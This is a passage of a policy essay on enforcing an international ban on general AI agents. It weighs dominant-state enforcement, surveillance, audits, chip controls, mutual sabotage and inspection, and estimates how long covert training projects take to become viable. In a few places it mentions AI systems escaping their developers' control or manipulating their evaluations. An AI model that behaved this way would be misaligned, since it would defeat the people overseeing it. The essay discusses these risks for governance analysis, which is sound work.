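The low threshold for a shutdown makes it harder for a would-be dictator to keep the chips running. With 15 members and a 30% rule, any 5 could shut the chips down, so the dictator would need 11 governments on their side. If a shutdown needed a simple majority of 8, 8 friendly governments would be enough to block it. The drawback of the low threshold is that 5 frightened or hostile states could shut down a safe project. The author leaves the exact figure open and says it might have to be above 50%.

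The plan is designed to manage general AI and would restrain an enforcer with narrow tools much less. Narrow tools usually need far less computing power than frontier models, so an enforcer could hand over most of its chips and still run its satellite classifiers and drones on the rest. A state that was already dominant would also have to agree to place its chips where other countries could switch them off. If it refused, the proposal would fall back on remote switches or missiles, and other countries would again face the difficulty of coercing a nuclear power.

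### Tools that can see only a little

An enforcer could limit its tools by design, for instance by training a classifier that recognises cooling towers but not faces. But an enforcer that wanted to get around this limit could train a second classifier on the same satellite images. The images are therefore more dangerous than the classifier, and so are the phone, bank and travel records an enforcer would collect to trace chips and people.

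It is safer to collect less information in the first place. In the 1990s the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on devices that could check a sealed container for weapons plutonium without revealing secret details of the warhead's design. The inspector would see only a green or red light, not the measurements. If the inspected country helps to build such a device and keeps hold of it, the inspectors cannot quietly add a second function, as the Americans did with the cameras in Iraq. The electricity meter that Kimpson and colleagues tested works on a similar principle. Two power readings a second can show that a building is training a model but reveal almost nothing about the people inside.

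How much an enforcer needs to see depends on what the ban forbids. It can police a compute threshold with meters, chip registers and site inspections, but to stop forbidden research or agents built from downloaded models, it might have to read scientists' messages and search ordinary people's computers. Unlike a cap on training runs, a ban on general agents in every form would therefore require the kind of surveillance most useful against dissidents. A supporter of the ban might see this as a reason to prefer a looser one with a less dangerous enforcer.

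### Audits and expiry dates

Outside auditors could inspect the enforcer's records of every search and operation, but they can check only what they receive. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked the US director of national intelligence, James Clapper, whether the National Security Agency collected any data on millions of Americans. Clapper said, "No, sir," and then, "Not wittingly." Three months later newspapers published documents from Edward Snowden, a contractor, showing that the agency was collecting the phone records of millions of one company's customers. Congress's oversight committees had secretly known about the programme and let it continue.

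In 2015, after the exposure, a federal appeals court ruled that the law did not authorise the programme, and Congress replaced it. The audit failed while the agency wanted to hide the programme, but someone with access exposed it, and institutions the agency could not ignore then acted. An AI enforcer with fewer employees would have fewer people who could do the same.

Rival governments would find the enforcer especially hard to audit. Katzke and Futerman argue that verification works best for activities that are easy to distinguish from civilian work and not essential to a country's economy. They think a superintelligence project would meet both conditions. Narrow tools meet neither. For example, the program that finds smuggled chips may differ only slightly from one that a bank uses against fraud. Other states would find it far easier to verify that the enforcer was not training a general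 agent than to verify what it was doing with its narrow tools.

An expiry date is meant to end the enforcer's mandate automatically, without relying on auditors. Legislatures often extend powers that were due to expire. In 2001 the US Congress gave 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act an end date of December 2005, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. The Security Council could make renewal harder by requiring a new vote, which any permanent member could veto. It used a similar rule for the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. When Britain, France and Germany triggered that clause in 2025, Russia and China refused to recognise the result, so even an automatic rule depended on governments treating it as binding.

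When the enforcer's mandate expires, it loses permission to act but keeps its tools. Expiry therefore constrains it most when something it needs expires too. In September 1991 the Philippine Senate voted 12 to 11 against extending the treaty that let the United States use its naval base at Subic Bay. The Americans left the following year, although their country had never been stronger relative to its rivals. They had little reason to resist, since the Cold War was ending and a volcano had already wrecked their main air base nearby. Still, other countries could grant an enforcer airfield leases, access to their networks and permission codes for chips for a fixed time, then refuse to renew them.

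### Institutions that raise the price of cheating

The political scientist G. John Ikenberry gives the most developed argument that a dominant state can restrain itself credibly. In *After Victory* (2001), he studies the settlements that followed major wars that left one state much stronger than the rest. That state could dominate the others, withdraw or build an order that they would accept. Ikenberry argues that building such an order can be in the leader's interest. The leader gives up some freedom of action while it is strong, and in return gets an arrangement that weaker states support and that may last after its lead has shrunk.

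Ikenberry argues that institutions let a powerful state bind itself because they are hard to leave. After 1945 the United States tied itself to its allies through NATO, trade rules and shared economic bodies. Officials built careers in them, companies invested on the assumption that they would last, and allied governments gained regular ways to influence decisions in Washington. He thinks democracies are better at binding themselves this way because outsiders can watch their debates, lobby their legislators and see policy changes coming.

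In the example of the enforcer and its rival, binding would work by making the enforcer lose more from exploiting the rival than it gains. Suppose that the enforcer would lose 40 in trade, bases and alliances if it broke the agreement. It would gain only 37 by cutting the rival's later share from 45 to 8, so it would do better to keep its word even if it had no good intentions, and the rival would have no reason to fight.

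Randall Schweller, a realist critic of Ikenberry, answered in 2001 that institutions do little to restrain a leading state that is determined to act. Later events supported his view. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 against the wishes of France and Germany, two of its closest allies. In 2018 it left the nuclear deal with Iran, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying. Ikenberry himself had warned in 2002 that American policy after the 11 September attacks was abandoning the restraint he described.

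NATO survived the quarrel over Iraq, and the United States spent money and lost support because of the war, so the institutions increased the consequences of invading even though they did not prevent it. The consequences would have to be greater for an enforcer of the ban. The order Ikenberry studied was also among allies, who had come to trust one another over years of dealings. China has no comparable stake in American institutions, and its trust would matter most.

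The argument is also weaker in this case because binding relies on the leader needing its partners' markets, soldiers and consent. The more an enforcer could do with its own tools, the less it would lose by offending anyone. Chip supply is the main exception, since the most advanced manufacturing depends on firms in Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Those countries' governments could tie the enforcer's access to new chips to its conduct, if they were willing to risk its anger.

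### The deterrents that rivals keep

Rivals' nuclear weapons are a more convincing check on the enforcer than any treaty, because the enforcer does not control them and they would still exist if it broke every agreement. As long as those weapons could survive a first strike, the enforcer would lack a decisive strategic advantage, and its rivals could refuse demands that threatened their survival.

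Nuclear weapons restrain only the enforcer's most extreme conduct, and they protect only the few countries that have them or have an ally that does. No government would start a nuclear war because the enforcer had stolen industrial secrets or tapped a minister's phone. Other countries' weapons also can't protect the enforcer's own citizens. If the United States were the enforcer, China's missiles could not protect an American journalist from an American surveillance programme.

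An enforcer looking for AI projects hidden in military bases might want a system that tracks every missile submarine and mobile launcher, but such a system would weaken the nuclear deterrent of the states it tracked. Katzke and Futerman argue that a state expecting to lose its deterrent might choose a limited attack on its opponent's data centres and chip factories, betting that the war would stay limited. They were describing a race to superintelligence, but a state would have the same fear if the tracking system were a narrow AI.

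An enforcer that wanted rivals to trust this safeguard would have to leave their nuclear forces alone. It could agree not to track submarines, to keep its missile defences small and to stay out of nuclear command networks. A rival could check the missile defences, since interceptors and radars are visible, but not whether a program was secretly searching ocean-sensor data for submarines. The rival could respond to that doubt by building more warheads and launchers, which it would control itself. Each addition would also make it safer for the rival to refuse the enforcer's inspectors.

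## Could the ban outlast the enforcer's technological lead?

Premise 7 is that the ban can outlast the enforcer's technological lead. Whether it can depends on how long the enforcer stays ahead of its rivals in narrow tools, and how long general agents stay so expensive to build that an enforcer can find the people trying. If the enforcer lost its lead while training an agent still took a huge data centre, other states could take over the policing with meters, satellites and inspectors. But if a few dozen chips were enough, even an enforcer with the best tools would probably miss some projects.

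The ban might have to last a long time. Scher and colleagues would keep their proposed ban until people can build superintelligence safely, which they think could take decades.

### How far ahead are the leaders?

Most published measurements compare closed models, which stay on their developers' servers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. The best closed models are American and the best open-weight ones are mostly Chinese, so the comparison is a rough guide to the American lead over China.

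In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, on an index that combines many tests. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* put two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, four to seven months behind the frontier on hacking tasks. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

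The gap has not kept closing. An October result in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on cyber tests. Broader tests also show longer lags. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged DeepSeek V4-Pro about eight months behind overall. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), that model matched a six-month-old American one overall, but did much worse than Claude Opus 4.6 on a programming test that CAISI wrote and kept private. The gap may look smaller on public tests partly because models saw the questions in training.

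A model that is only a few months behind can still be much less reliable. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports tests of Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July, on The Last Ones, the simulated company network. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in 10 attempts, about three months after Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. On average it got through 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In a separate test of writing attack code, it gained full control of the target program in none of 41 tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average.

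A lead measured in months also lasts only if the leader keeps advancing. If the United States stopped developing general models and China did not, China would catch up in about the length of the lag. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would need around six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the agreement elsewhere, they think the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

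Chinese companies and agencies may also have unpublished models. Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that the real gap could be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest.

### The missing measurement

These figures all concern general models, but the enforcer's role depends on a lead in satellite analysis, cyber tools and drones. No published study estimates in months how large any such lead is. The available evidence covers what armed forces buy and use and what officials say, and it gives little support for a clear American lead.

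China's armed forces are seeking most of the tools an enforcer would want. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) is a study of more than 9,000 public requests for bids that the Chinese military issued in 2023 and 2024. The requests cover software for combining intelligence, choosing targets, finding ships and submarines, and controlling more than 80 aircraft at once. Most have small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests that the military wants to try many things quickly. The requests are evidence only of what the military wants, and the study leaves out classified projects.

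The United States may already be behind in drones. Harici, a Turkish news site, cites a New York Times report that American officials judged Chinese and Russian work on drones and autonomous systems to have overtaken their own. The defence analyst Paul Scharre argues that the era of reliable American technological superiority is ending. The United States once had major advantages in stealth and precision-guided weapons, but Scharre (2026) expects no such advantage in drones and AI, because both are spreading to smaller states and armed groups.

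Even where the United States has good software, its armed forces can use only part of what it offers. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) describes most of the military's AI as narrow applications that help people process data. The best known is Maven, a targeting system that relied mainly on computer vision for years. According to an official quoted in the paper, computer vision raised the number of targets the system could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and adding Anthropic's Claude raised it to 5,000. Yet American forces struck about 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran, or some 340 a day. The software could have supplied nearly 15 times as many. Steckler, a former army aviation officer, thinks the bombing brought no strategic success.

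Maven's jump from 1,000 to 5,000 came from a general language model, which the ban would let the enforcer keep using. But if the ban, or the limits on training that go with it, stopped developers from making better language models, an enforcer that obeyed its own ban would lose a way of improving its narrow tools. Its rivals would lose it too, but a rival that was behind would have more room to catch up by copying what already worked.

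Steckler also blames habits, procurement rules and a weakened industrial base for the slow spread of military AI. The US Army took 12 years to replace its fitness test. Mass-producing drones would require substitutes for Chinese components, and those substitutes do not yet exist. An enforcer that leads in research might therefore still equip its soldiers with worse tools than its rivals have.

The ban lets rivals keep improving their narrow AI, and they could hire researchers it put out of work. A lead in narrow AI could last for years in a field where the enforcer has data nobody else can get, such as recordings of submarines, but it seems unlikely to last for decades in every field.

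### How long a small project stays too small

A general agent can become easier to build even if the enforcer keeps its lead, because better methods let developers train a model of the same ability with less computation. A covert project that is far too small today may be big enough in a few years, even if it never buys another chip.

Suppose that training a general agent now takes a certain amount of computation, and a covert project has only 1/R of it. If training becomes g times more efficient every year, the computation required falls by a factor of g^t after t years. The project has enough when g^t equals R, so the time it has to wait is

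t = ln R / ln g

R = 1,000 is a useful case because it is the ratio between Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷ FLOP and the 10²⁴ that the MIRI treaty allows. If training a general agent took 10²⁷ FLOP today and training efficiency tripled every year, it would take 10²⁴ in about 6.3 years. A hidden site with 1,000 H100s could complete that training run in two to four weeks.

But a covert project could also run for longer. In a year at full speed, 1,000 H100s would do about 1/32 of the computation that Aguirre's cap allows. That lowers R to 32 and roughly halves the wait before the project could start.

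| Yearly gain in efficiency (g) | Wait if R = 1,000 | Wait if R = 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.3 years | 3.2 years |
| 6 | 3.9 years | 1.9 years |
| 16 | 2.5 years | 1.3 years |
| 60 | 1.7 years | 0.8 years |

The lowest rate, about 3 times a year, comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024). Most of the team worked at Epoch AI, which also uses the figure of 3. They estimated that from 2012 to 2023, the computation language models needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. The margin of error was 5 to 14 months, or gains of 1.8 to 5.3 times a year, so a rate of 6 is slightly above that range.

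The two highest rates come from MIRI. In December 2025 Aaron Scher published a quick analysis of models from 2023 to 2025, warning that it might contain major mistakes. He looked at how much less computation later developers needed to match existing models, and got yearly gains of 16 to 60 times, depending on how he combined the results. He included improvements made after the main training run, whereas Ho and colleagues studied only the main run.

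The right estimate for a covert project depends partly on when the ban begins. Scher's estimate measures the cost of catching up with what others have built, and some of the gain it finds may come from training on stronger models' answers. If companies had already built general agents before the ban, a covert developer would know that it was possible and roughly how to do it, and might have a stronger model to learn from. If nobody had, the developer would have to discover how to build them, so a lower rate is more plausible.

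The formula doesn't give R's starting value, which is unknown because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous general agent takes. If a developer could build one by adding a program to a model that is already public, then R is 1 or less, and there is no wait.

### Would the ban slow the research?

All the rates in the table come from years when thousands of researchers could work freely, publish and test their ideas on large clusters. A ban that worked should lower g, especially if it covered research, as the MIRI treaty would. In a post on states that stay outside the treaty, MIRI adds that members would forbid their citizens to fund, teach or supply banned research anywhere in the world. Members would also pay for former AI developers to move into safer work, making them more expensive for an outsider to hire.

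If these measures cut progress to about a quarter of the slowest pace in the table, so that g falls from 3 to 1.3, a project with a thousandth of the necessary computation would have to wait 26 years. For a ban to last 20 years at g = 3, every covert project would have to start with less than about one part in 3.5 billion of the computation required, compared with one part in 190 at g = 1.3. No realistic improvement in finding chips could make up for that difference, so restrictions on research affect how long the ban lasts more than the enforcer's tools do, though they are also the hardest part to police.

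A covert project with few chips might also gain less from known methods than a large laboratory did, and it would have less computing power for finding new ones. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that most of the efficiency gained since 2012 came from methods that help more as training runs get larger, above all the transformer. Small models improved far more slowly than the usual estimates imply.

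Chips also fail, and MIRI expects the stock of useful hardware outside the treaty to shrink because members would not replace it. If a covert project lost 10% of its chips every year, its wait would grow only from 6.3 to 7.0 years at g = 3, but from 26 to 44 years at g = 1.3. If efficiency rose by less than about 11% a year, the gains would not make up for the lost chips, and the project would never have enough computing power.

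MIRI acknowledges that better algorithms in states outside the treaty could cancel the members' advantage in computing power, but thinks this would take a state with few chips many years. That seems right if research slows down as planned. But at the rates of algorithmic progress Scher measured, even a project with a thousandth of the computation would make up the difference in under three years.

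The enforcer could lower its limits as methods improved. The MIRI treaty would let its technical body lower them immediately for 30 days, unless the Executive Council objected. But they can fall only so far. At g = 3, a single H100 would be as dangerous in about two and a half years as 16 are today. The enforcer would then have to inspect universities, hospitals and small companies, and its false alarms would multiply. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models that fit on consumer graphics cards match the best models of a year or less before. This finding is about running models, not training them, but a ban on general agents has to cover both.

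### Keohane on cooperation after hegemony

If the enforcer's lead lasts for years and the ban has to last for decades, something else must eventually support the ban. The political scientist Robert Keohane gave the best-known reason for thinking this possible in *After Hegemony* (1984). He argued that the rich market economies could go on cooperating once the United States no longer dominated them, with the help of international regimes, the sets of rules, procedures and shared expectations that governments develop in areas such as trade and money.

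Keohane accepted that a dominant state makes regimes easier to create. But maintaining a regime is easier than creating one, so governments may keep a regime that they could no longer agree to set up. A regime gives governments information about what the others are doing, so they worry less about being cheated. It also makes new agreements easier to reach, because negotiators don't have to start again every time. And because the same governments deal with one another on many subjects for years, a government that cheats on one subject damages its reputation on the others.

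His evidence was mixed. After the 1973 oil crisis, the United States and other importers set up the International Energy Agency to share oil in an emergency. When the Iranian revolution disrupted supplies in 1979, the agency failed to stop its members from bidding against one another. It did somewhat better the next year, when the Iran-Iraq war began.

Parts of this argument fit the ban well. Data-centre meters, chip registers and inspections provide the information that Keohane thought regimes existed to supply, and most of them depend more on the host country's consent than on a lead in AI. A dominant state could use its lead to get them set up, and they could stay in place after it lost that lead.

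The mechanism he relied on is weaker here, because it depends on a cheat having to deal with the others afterwards. Suppose that keeping to the ban is worth 10 a year to a government, and that it values each future year at 90% of the one before, so the ban is worth 100 to it in total. It would comply if cheating brought a single gain of 30 and ended the cooperation. But suppose it believes that a covert general agent has a 25% chance of giving it a lasting dominance worth 500, and will otherwise leave it with nothing. Cheating is then worth 125, more than the ban, and a bad reputation would hardly matter to a government that expected to dominate the others.

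A government loses its incentive to break the ban if it believes that a general agent would escape its control, because it would then expect building one to end in disaster. Keohane's regimes among allies depended on common interests, and a regime for the ban would depend on a common belief about the danger. Inspections could assure a government that the others weren't cheating, but they couldn't convince it that general agents are dangerous.

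### Chips, norms and rivals

Control of chip manufacture could support the ban without any lead in narrow tools. MIRI describes a concentrated industry in which American companies design most AI chips, the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes almost all of them, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Three Korean and American companies dominate the special memory the chips need. China is trying to reproduce each of these steps, but MIRI considers its progress slow.

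Control of advanced chipmaking could last longer than a lead in software, because a factory takes longer to copy than a program. But several countries share that control, so the enforcer would keep it only as long as they agreed. It would also work best with China in the coalition. MIRI calls it "virtually impossible" for any outside country to make the best chips if the United States, China and their close allies cooperate. If China were outside, control would last only until Chinese factories caught up.

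A ban might also last because governments stop wanting to break it. Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described in 1998 how a norm can spread from a few campaigners to many governments until officials no longer question it. They noted that a norm seldom spreads rapidly before about a third of all states have adopted it. The abolition of the slave trade followed roughly this path, but it took most of a century.

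Internalised norms change behaviour, but they don't prevent every violation. When the scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin babies, scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison for three years, but the babies had already been born. A norm can survive a violation like this, but the ban's supporters fear that a single violation of the ban could do irreparable harm. Governments can also endorse a norm and secretly ignore it. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention against biological weapons and then greatly expanded its programme for making them.

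The most dependable support would be a rival that wanted the ban for its own reasons and could detect violations itself. Moscow's warning about the South African test site in 1977 was useful because the Soviet Union had its own satellites. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues likewise supports separate efforts by the United States and China to verify compliance, so if one fell behind in AI, the other could still watch for violations. The enforcer should therefore want its rival to have good narrow tools, at least for detection, although every improvement in them would shorten its own lead.

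### Waiting for the enforcer to weaken

All these supports take time to develop, and other governments have a reason not to help. A government that expects the enforcer to lose its lead in a few years may prefer to stall and keep its laboratories until then.

Suppose a government plans ten years ahead and expects its general-agent project to bring 10 units of benefit a year. The enforcer can impose penalties of 15 units a year, but only while it keeps its technological lead. If the government expects the lead to last all ten years, it complies, because defying the ban would bring 150 units of penalties and 100 of benefit. If it expects the lead to last three years, the penalties total only 45 units, so it defies the ban from the first day. The break-even point is a lead of six years and eight months. To deter this government with a three-year lead, the enforcer would need penalties of more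 than 33 units a year, over twice the original level.

An enforcer with a short lead would therefore have to be harsher than one with a long lead, and harshness gives other states more reason to build up their own strength. The enforcer may also be tempted to attack while it is still stronger. Powell's argument about promises applies here with the positions reversed, because the enforcer now expects to be weaker later and has to wonder whether a rival that complies today will keep complying.

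Critics of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran made a version of this objection. Many of the deal's main limits on enrichment were due to expire after 10 or 15 years, and the critics expected Iran to keep its programme in good order until then. Defenders replied that 10 or 15 years of inspections were better than none. When President Trump withdrew the United States in 2018, he named the expiry dates among his main reasons. The deal collapsed before the main limits expired, so it did not settle the dispute.

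MIRI worries that the problem could arise suddenly, if a state thinks it can finish a superintelligence before anyone stops it. Other governments that still have their own chips and doubt that sabotage would work might then leave the agreement and join the race.

The objection is strongest when the penalties depend on the enforcer's lead. Other penalties, such as chip makers selling only to members, can outlast it. In the example, a government that expected to be short of chips for all ten years would have nothing to wait for. The enforcer would do better to announce early that it will hand its powers to a joint body on a fixed date, because other governments would then plan for the body instead of the enforcer's decline. They would still have to believe that the body could punish them. The enforcer is also most likely to be able to create such a body while its lead is large, when it has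 the least immediate need to share power.

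## Does a ban need a dominant enforcer at all?

The case for a dominant enforcer rests on the assumption that one state with the best tools would police the ban better than several evenly matched states. None of the seven premises supports that assumption. Premises 2 and 3 are only that superior tools can find and stop violators. Two equal powers might do that together, or deter each other with threats. The countries that supply the world's chips might do part of this work without any lead in AI tools.

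### Why two rivals might police together

Katzke and Futerman argue that the beliefs behind a US race for superintelligence are reasons to prefer that nobody builds it. Someone who wants the United States to race must believe that the first superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that rival governments know this. Katzke and Futerman accept both beliefs and say three dangers follow from them. A system that could defeat any army could also defeat the state that built it, if that state lost control. A rival might attack before it lost its nuclear deterrent. The few people in command of a successful project could overpower their own government.

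Two governments could share that preference and still race. In a prisoner's dilemma, each does better by racing whatever the other does, but in what Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma, each wants to race only if it expects the other to. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a government should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too, so even very imperfect inspections could be enough. Katzke and Futerman also doubt that a treaty would need to be backed by air strikes, because a government with even limited trust in its rival would have no reason to cheat.

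The conclusion depends on how little a state gains by racing alone. The table changes only that number.

| Value of racing alone | How likely the rival's restraint must be |
|---|---|
| 2 | More than 11% |
| 9 | More than 50% |
| 9.9 | More than 91% |
| 12 | No likelihood is enough |

A government that expects to control its superintelligence will put the value of racing alone well above 10. Trump seems to be in this position. He has said that whoever wins superintelligence wins, and The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) quotes him telling Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the technology is "almost completely good". Katzke and Futerman's argument does not persuade a leader who believes both things unless he first becomes more worried about losing control.

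They also describe a government that sees the danger and races anyway. It estimates a 10% chance of losing control of its own system if it races, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it holds back. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so racing seems less dangerous to it. To change its mind, inspections would have to bring the 20% below 10%, which is much easier than finding every covert project.

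The argument applies better to superintelligence than to general agents as a whole. A general agent that runs a hospital cannot defeat an army, so a state that built one in secret might benefit and believe it risked little. Katzke and Futerman think arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, and hope instead for an agreement on the largest projects. Joint policing would therefore suit a cap on training runs better than a ban on every general agent.

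### "We can't verify"

David Sacks, a senior adviser to Trump on AI, rejected an agreement with China in September 2026. He said that, unlike in the Cold War with the Soviet Union, "we don't have trust and we can't verify" (Associated Press, *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation*, 2026). He added that China had already refused to slow down, and that the United States should not "hand the whole ball game to China".

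Sacks is right about much of what the ban forbids, because algorithm research and agents built from downloaded models leave little for an outsider to check. His argument is weaker for large training runs, which need buildings that satellites can find and electricity that meters can record. The Cold War agreements were also narrower than his comparison suggests. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile launchers, which each side could count from space, but did not limit warheads.

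His objection weakens the case for a lone enforcer even more. If Americans could not check a China that had agreed to inspections, they would have less chance of checking one that had refused, because a lead in AI does not give inspectors access.

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Shlomit Wagman (2026), who used to run Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, accepts that the two countries lack trust. She thinks a pact only has to make cheating detectable, with consequences serious enough that complying is the better choice. Rather than negotiate a speed limit for AI, the two governments would agree in advance on warning signs and pause specified work when those signs appeared. Her examples include AI doing a fast-growing share of AI research, attempts by models to manipulate their tests, and unusual jumps in chip use. Only the jump in chip use would be at all visible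 from abroad. To detect the others, a government would depend on inspectors or whistleblowers inside its rival's companies.

Yuyuantantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state media, wrote before the September summit that substantive talks could begin only after Washington showed that its safety rules bound American companies, the Associated Press reported. Baruch and Gromyko deadlocked over a similar question of who should go first. The United States could meet the Chinese condition by regulating its own companies, but having superior AI would not help it do so.

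So far the two governments have agreed on very little that could lead to joint policing. VOA reported in mid-November that an emergency mechanism for AI incidents, which they had discussed in September, was not yet operating. Bessent had also said they would look for ways to share methods of testing advanced systems. In Shenzhen, Trump assured Xi that the two countries would stay out of trouble while both men were in power, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (The Straits Times, 2026). But Trump's term ends in January 2029, and the ban might have to last for decades.

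### Mutual sabotage

Rivals who can't cooperate might still restrain each other by threatening sabotage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. They expect rivals to sabotage any state's bid for dominance through AI. A rival would start by spying, then secretly corrupt the model or its training data. If that failed, it could openly launch a cyberattack on the data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre.

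Hendrycks and his co-authors think that this standoff already exists and that governments need only recognise it, without a treaty. They dismiss a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the abilities it would forbid and no one could verify compliance. They also dismiss a single project that seeks a monopoly, because China would not wait for it to finish.

The scheme works only if each side can wreck the other's projects. Suppose a project costs 20 and would be worth 100 to its owner if completed. If a rival can stop it 90% of the time, the expected return is 10, so the owner would lose 10 on average by trying. If better defences cut the rival's success rate to 50%, the expected return rises to 50, and the owner goes ahead.

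In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting missile defences so that both would stay vulnerable. Hendrycks and his co-authors want similar understandings that nobody will fortify large data centres. They doubt that fortification would be worthwhile anyway, since a data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long to build and still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

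If one state dominated in narrow AI tools, it would upset this balance of mutual sabotage. With much better cyber defences and interceptors, it could sabotage its rivals' projects while protecting its own. Once its rivals could no longer sabotage it, nothing in the scheme would stop it from building the system it denied to everyone else.

Parity also has drawbacks. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to attack to be common knowledge, yet they value covert attacks partly because these leave few signs. A government that blames its failed training run on faulty chips won't learn that trying again is risky. Any rival may also act on its own judgement, so one government's mistake is enough to start a conflict. The threat of attack covers only projects that might bring dominance. No one would risk a war over a hospital's general agent, so ordinary violations of the ban would go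 unpunished. Hendrycks and colleagues also do not intend the standoff to last for decades.

### A suppliers' club

In a third arrangement, the countries that make or finance chips could refuse to supply violators. The closest existing group is Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on technology supply chains. The United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea founded it in Washington on 12 December 2025 (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit*, 2025). By August 2026 it had 25 signatories, according to *Pax Silica Timeline* (2026) by ITIF, a Washington think tank.

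The founding text, reproduced in the *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), covers minerals, energy, chips, networks and AI models. Members say they understand the importance of cooperating to enforce their "respective policies" on sensitive technology, so each country keeps its own rules and there is no common rule to enforce.

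Ten participants, the seven founders plus India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, went further on 15 November 2026 by signing the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints the text, which describes a "shared endeavor" to protect infrastructure such as ports, power supplies and data networks, and technology whose theft or illicit transfer would give hostile actors a military, intelligence or economic advantage. The State Department proposed five working groups, on pro-innovation policy, the adoption of AI, supply chains, security hubs, and security and resilience.

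The declaration sets no limit on what anyone may train and provides for no inspections or penalties. It protects the supply chain from outsiders, whereas a ban would also have to restrict the members. Pax Silica leans away from such restrictions. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports that in June nearly three dozen countries signed a separate Pax Silica statement favoring pro-growth policies over strict AI regulation. Jacob Helberg, who convened the San Francisco meeting, warned governments that month against approaching AI mainly through restriction.

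Still, a later government could use the same club for a different purpose. Members that make chips could sell only to buyers who accepted meters and inspectors, and this leverage would not depend on better satellite analysis. But each supplier would be tempted to sell while the others refused. The club would also need more members than signed in San Francisco. Taiwan, home of TSMC, and the Netherlands, home of ASML, are not among the ten, though the European Commission signed the founding declaration for the EU in June.

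China would be outside the club and already regards it as hostile. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), in the official Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, describes an "exclusive small circle" that blockades the AI supply chain. In July China launched its own World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with 29 founding members including Russia and Pakistan. Pax Silica also has opponents within member countries. Tens of thousands of Filipinos protested against a proposed technology hub about the size of 3,000 football fields, according to Maxwell (2026), in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF*.

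### Why inspection exposes targets

Governments seldom sign arms-control treaties, even though arms races waste money that both sides could spend on something else. Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) attributes this to the problem of monitoring, and Katzke and Futerman build on its explanation. A treaty needs monitoring close enough to show whether a state is complying, but the same monitoring can show a rival how that state's forces work and how to attack them. A state may therefore feel safer in an arms race than under inspections thorough enough for both sides to trust the treaty.

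An inspector who walks through a data centre learns most of what a saboteur needs to know: where the power comes in, how the cooling works and which software runs the machines. She may also learn about any military work done there, such as processing satellite images. Katzke and Futerman think the problem is manageable in the case of superintelligence, because rivals can already see the largest sites from space and governments could keep military computing out of them. They warn that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would make control harder.

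A state takes a greater risk by admitting inspectors from a stronger power. Suppose a treaty gives a state 10 units of benefit, and inspections do 4 units of harm by exposing its secrets when the inspecting power is no stronger than it is. If that power gains the tools to destroy whatever it finds, exposing the same secrets might do 12 units of harm, and the state will refuse. Inspections between equals are also risky, since a small leak can matter a great deal when two forces are closely matched. But each side receives as much information as it gives, and either could respond to an attack.

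### Would tools that report only compliance help?

The trade-off would ease if inspections revealed only whether a site was complying. Hendrycks and his co-authors speculate that an AI could examine a facility's code and commands on site and give a simple verdict. The operators could then wipe the AI, whereas a human inspector would remember what she had seen.

Kimpson and colleagues' power meter is a cruder version that needs no access to the code, but it cannot show what kind of model a site is training. An AI that reads the code could in principle identify the kind of model, but it would have to understand every kind of software. That would make it closer to a broad language model than to a narrow tool, though the ban would allow it as long as it pursued no goals of its own.

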